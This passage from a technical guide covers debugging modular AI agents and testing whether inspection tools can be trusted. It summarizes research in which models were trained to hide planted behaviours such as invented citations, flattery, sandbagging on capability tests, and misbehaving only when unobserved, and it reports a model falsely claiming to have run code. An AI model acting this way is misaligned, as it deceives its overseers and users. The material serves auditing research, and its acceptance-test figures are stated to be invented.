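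### Loosening the connections

The most direct remedy is to weaken the connections between modules. In the steering example, lowering k from 0.9 to 0.3 makes the combined error shrink by 42% per step. But the steering then responds only a third as strongly when the robot leaves its path, so weaker connections can make an agent slower to correct real problems.

Removing connections altogether can make errors harder to contain. According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, teams in which agents check each other's work contain errors better than teams whose agents work independently. Sending all messages through a central agent limits the damage a worker can do, but Xie and colleagues' results show that it also makes the central agent's mistakes more dangerous. If Goertzel is right about synergy, a weakly connected architecture would be easier to debug partly because it could do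 less.

### Monitoring the whole system

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model teams, notes that in tightly coupled teams a local error can set off others and obscure the original cause. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, so checks on each component can't replace checks on the whole system.

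Some useful quantities depend on more than one module. In the steering example, x passes through zero during every swing, so a single reading can look normal. The combined size of x and y rises at every step, so it reveals the problem sooner. Someone has to identify this quantity before it can be monitored, and calculating it requires readings of both modules from the same moment.

Xie and colleagues track the share of agents in a team that rely on a given claim. Their software also splits messages into individual claims and records each one's source, so a developer can trace a false claim to the agent that introduced it. It can work from old logs or check messages as agents send them. When used live, it kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

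*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes a simpler measure, the change in a hallucination score from one agent to the next. The score rises when an agent makes the errors worse and falls when it corrects some of them.

Both approaches need extra computation and usually a language model to judge the text, and that model can be wrong. The share of agents relying on a claim can also reach 100% whether the claim is true or false, so the monitor needs some independent way to check it.

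### Architectures that observe themselves

Thórisson's remedy is to have the architecture model its own operation. He proposes building it from very small components with simple functions that it can inspect, because large components with hidden workings are too hard for it to model. An early framework of this kind, Ikon Flux, ran a system with hundreds of thousands of components in public theatre performances in Paris in 2005.

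Thórisson, Eric Nivel and colleagues later developed AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) along these lines. AERA learns many small models that predict what will happen next, keeps those that predict well, and can apply the same process to its own activity. In the steering example, such a system might predict that each correction will reduce the robot's error. If the error kept growing instead, the failed predictions would indicate a fault in the connection between the two modules, which neither module's own tests cover.

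The drawback is that the system has far more parts. A hundred thousand components form about 5 billion pairs, and because the architecture changes itself, the developer may find a different system after each run. Thórisson acknowledged, based on the theatre system, that much work remained on debugging and analysing such architectures. The part that observes the system can also be faulty or learn a wrong model of the other parts, so the developer still needs a recording made from outside the system to check it against.

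## Checking that an inspection tool can be trusted

A faulty inspection tool can be worse than none, because it can lead the developer to look for a fault in the wrong place. When an agent fails for unknown reasons, the developer can't tell a correct reading from a wrong one, so it is best to test the tool first where the answer is known. One test is to use it on a system that people understand completely and check whether it describes correctly how that system works. Another is to plant a fault and see whether the tool finds it. The developer should also run a control that contains nothing to find, to check for false positives.

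### A microprocessor running video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or changes numbers held in small stores called registers, using a separate circuit for arithmetic. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the state of each one. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as the chip's behaviour.

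"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling a simulated chip's transistors one at a time as it ran three games, much as neuroscientists study damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and no circuit is specific to a game. But someone who didn't know the design might conclude from these results that the chip has a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

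Recordings of the transistors' activity were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the five that Jonas and Kording show in their paper have no direct role in setting that brightness. The average activity of small regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation.

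Jonas and Kording then used the regional averages to infer which parts of the chip influence which others. They used Granger causality, which tests whether a signal can be predicted better from its own past and another signal's past together than from its own past alone. The results correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But they also showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The correct results could be distinguished from the wrong ones only because the chip's design was known.

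*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* reduced the activity of all the transistors in a chip to six signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose was known. One of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the line that switches between reading and writing memory. Both matches are real, but they don't show that the chip fetches and decodes instructions.

The experiment's design partly explains these results. Starting a game uses many circuits at once, so damage to unrelated circuits can have the same visible effect. The chip also never got past starting the games, so the data left out much of what it can do. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. A developer can create a similar test for an agent by choosing a task that depends mainly on one module.

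The transistor removals would be more useful for repair than for explanation. If a chip started two of the games but not the third, and the cause was a single dead transistor, the results would narrow the search from 3,510 transistors to at most 385. The results would help much less if two transistors had failed or the problem was in a game nobody had tested.

### Whether the chip is a fair test

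In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between a chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and they may respond differently to the same situation. A chip can run any program, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware", and learning keeps changing it. Jonas and Kording agree that generalizing from a chip requires care, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

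Some of these differences would make a brain harder to analyse. Spare circuits, for example, make removing one part at a time less informative. The objection about software is also weaker for an architecture such as Soar, which, like the chip, runs whatever program it receives. It applies more to language models, because training shapes the network that does the computing.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) suggests that artificial neural networks are a better test of neuroscience's tools. They share some basic properties with brains, and researchers can observe and change every part. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know how a system works may credit a tool with finding what they already knew. With a trained network, they would use the tool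 to form a hypothesis and then test it with a new experiment on the network. When a developer uses a system whose workings are known, someone who doesn't know them should operate the tool.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) followed up the removal experiment in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, using a small network that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing one particular neuron with all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score, but removing only the neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal.

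They then removed many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, its average contribution to the score across these combinations. The neuron that had seemed unimportant was the most important by this measure.

The same calculation works for the previous section's agent with two overlapping memories. Removing A lowers its success rate by 2 points if B is present and by 67 if B is already gone, so A's Shapley value is the average, 34.5 points. B's is 35.5, and the two values add up to the full 70-point loss from removing both.

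However, in the agent whose two modules depended on each other, each module had a Shapley value of 35. The measure can't distinguish parts that can replace each other from parts that depend on each other, so a developer should look at the separate results as well as the average.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Few agents are as well understood as the chip, but a developer can plant a fault in almost any agent. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with language models by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. Some versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to admit to its behaviour.

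An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tools available to the investigator | Needs the model's activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | No | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically generated texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
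| Conversation, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically generated openings for the model's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

Whether internal access helped depended on how the model had been trained. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The same tools made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and given the weaker training. For both kinds of model given the stronger training, the tools lowered success by about 4 percentage points. Averaged over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

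Internal access clearly helped in one case. The investigator identified a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. Even in that case, two of the tools that use only prompts did slightly better, succeeding in 15 runs each.

Some tools did harm by producing false leads. When the researchers changed activations to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time investigating these. The scoring doesn't fully capture this problem because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. A tool that leads to one correct guess and nine wrong ones scores the same as a tool that leads only to the correct one.

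Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two earlier exercises with human investigators. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. In the other, investigators could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities from prompts and replies alone.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave readable traces in its activations, and inserted errors can leave clues in logs, as they did in the benchmark *Who&When Pro*. Planting each fault in more than one way helps show whether a tool detects the fault or a trace of the planting method. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of their models, covering six behaviours, to develop the tools. Success on the other eight behaviours therefore better indicates how the tools would perform on new ones.

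A newer method compares models that have a hidden behaviour with matched controls that don't. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when told that nobody would review their replies. Ten ways of prompting the models to reveal this behaviour failed to distinguish them from their controls.

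The researchers then trained a small part of each model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, because a model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it openly. When they trained 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. The models learned nothing when the researchers trained too few parameters, and both models in a pair learned equally well when they trained too many.

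A developer investigating a real model usually has no matched control, so Kane and colleagues also compared different behaviours in the same model. For each behaviour, they divided the score after partial training by the score after full training. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When they trained 5% of its parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model.

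This is encouraging because nobody planted the false claims. But the developer has to suspect a behaviour before writing examples of it, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic investigation.

### Controls with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the ones that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that tools for inspecting neural networks need a similar control, such as a network with the same structure but random weights.

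In 2018, researchers tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most for a network's answer, by randomizing the network's weights. Some maps still looked plausible afterward, so looking plausible was no evidence that a map reflected anything the network had learned.

Probes can also fail the random-weights control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe that used the activations of a language network with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, which the probe can use. Control tasks, which train probes on random labels, address a related problem.

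*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on trained and random Pythia language models of various sizes. For each feature, a language model wrote a description from examples, then used it to judge which words in new examples activated the feature. In the larger models, these judgments were about as accurate for features from random networks as for features from trained ones. When the researchers replaced the representation of each input word with fresh random numbers, accuracy fell almost to chance.

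Many features in random networks responded to only one word or a few. Features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract.

Contributors to the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* replied that features for a single word are the easiest to describe, so a large number of them would raise the average score. One also pointed out that Anthropic had run the same control on a small network in 2023 and could make little sense of the features from random weights, except those that responded to a single word. On this view, the scoring method is at fault, and sparse autoencoders may still find something real in trained networks. This explanation fits the evidence from Heap and colleagues, but a developer who relied on the average score would still have been misled.

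Later work found similar problems even in trained networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. They found mainly the common features, which is a concern for debugging because a rare failure may involve a rare feature.

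Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a real language model while keeping each feature's direction close to its random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72.

This control is weaker than it sounds, because the autoencoders could still learn a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A turn that large could give it a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was originally at a right angle to it. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

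When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score on the editing test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But on a test of whether single features match concepts such as sentiment, the score was still 0.70 in one setting, the same as for an ordinary autoencoder. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

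In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin recommends abandoning two measures in the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *MIB*, a separate benchmark, found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons at locating the variables a network uses in a computation.

A tool can pass the control with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that its method for finding features found none of the 175 it looked for in untrained versions of two models, but found 11 in an untrained version of a third, Mistral 7B. Repeating the analysis can also help. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that descriptions of features from a random network could score well, but the features did not recur when researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different starting point.

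*PhysSAE* (2026) found that shuffling the labels was too easy a control for networks trained to solve physical equations, since every quantity passed. The quantities vary smoothly across space, as do many signals in an untrained network, but shuffled labels don't. The study instead compared each result with results from untrained networks and from networks trained on other equations, and accepted it only if it exceeded 95% of them. A developer who has used shuffled labels to check clusters in a plot of activations should therefore also try an untrained network.

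Passing a control shows only that a result depends on training. Several incompatible explanations of the same network may pass, in which case the developer needs further interventions to choose between them.

### An acceptance test for a new tool

Before relying on a new tool, a developer can test it on the agent where it will be used. The results below are invented.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Result |
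|---|---|---|
| Faults found | Plant faults of types the tool's makers used during development | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Unseen fault types | Plant faults of types they never used | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| False alarms | Use the tool on runs without a fault | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Time to locate | Give people 30 minutes to find a fault, with the tool or with ordinary logs | Median of 12 minutes with the tool, 19 with logs |
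| Disturbance | Run the same tasks with and without the tool | Steps take 2% longer, with no clear change in failures |

The developer should decide in advance what counts as finding a fault and what results would be good enough. For example, a fault might count as found only if the first module the tool identifies is the right one. Someone else should plant the faults, so that the person using the tool doesn't know where they are.

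The result for unseen types is probably the best guide to future faults, but it is the least certain. The tool found 11 of 20, so its true detection rate could plausibly be from 34% to 74%. If all 20 faults were of one new type, the result would also be weak evidence about other types, so it is better to plant a few faults of each of several types. At least one type should involve an interaction, such as two modules that work correctly alone but oscillate when connected.

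The fault-free runs used to test the tool should include unusual ones, such as runs where the agent gets a rare task or a website responds slowly. A tool that flags anything unfamiliar as a fault may raise few false alarms on routine tasks but many in real use.

Time measurements can favour a bad tool if they leave out people who never find the fault. Suppose 6 of 10 people find it with the tool, taking 8 minutes on average, while 9 of 10 find it with logs, taking 12. The tool looks faster, but perhaps only because it failed on the harder cases. The developer should count everyone who runs out of time as taking longer than the limit and compare medians. Measuring success also matters because people can feel a tool helps when it doesn't, and user studies of debuggers have often been too small to show whether it does.

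It also helps to compare the tool with a simple alternative, such as asking a language model to read the log. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tools needed only prompts, and a comparison limited to tools that use activations would not have shown this.

### How many alarms are true

The invented tool finds 90% of familiar faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of runs without one. How far a developer can trust an alarm also depends on how common faults are. If a share q of runs contain a fault, the share of alarms that are true is

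0.9q / (0.9q + 0.05(1 − q))

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 runs and 1% of them contain a fault. The tool flags 90 of the 100 faulty runs and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

| Runs with a fault | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
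| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

A test in which half the runs contain a planted fault corresponds to the top row, and would make the tool's alarms look much more reliable than they would be in use. The tool finds only 55% of faults of unseen types, and if 1% of runs contain such a fault, 10% of its alarms are true.

When faults are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are true much more than finding the last few faults does. If 1% of runs had a fault, and the tool found every fault but raised false alarms on 5% of fault-free runs, 17% of its alarms would be true. If it found only 90% of faults but raised false alarms on 0.5% of fault-free runs, 65% would be true. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 fault-free runs with no alarms.

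The developer could also check every alarm with a second tool. If the second tool has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, 81 true alarms and about 25 false ones remain, so 77% are true. The improvement will be smaller if the tools make the same mistakes.

The problem is less severe when the developer already knows that a run failed. Suppose exactly one of the agent's 30 modules is at fault, and the tool checks each module with the same error rates. On average, it raises 0.9 true alarms and 1.45 false ones per failed run, so about 38% of its alarms are true. The developer then has two or three modules to test instead of 30, but the faulty module won't be among them in one failure out of ten.
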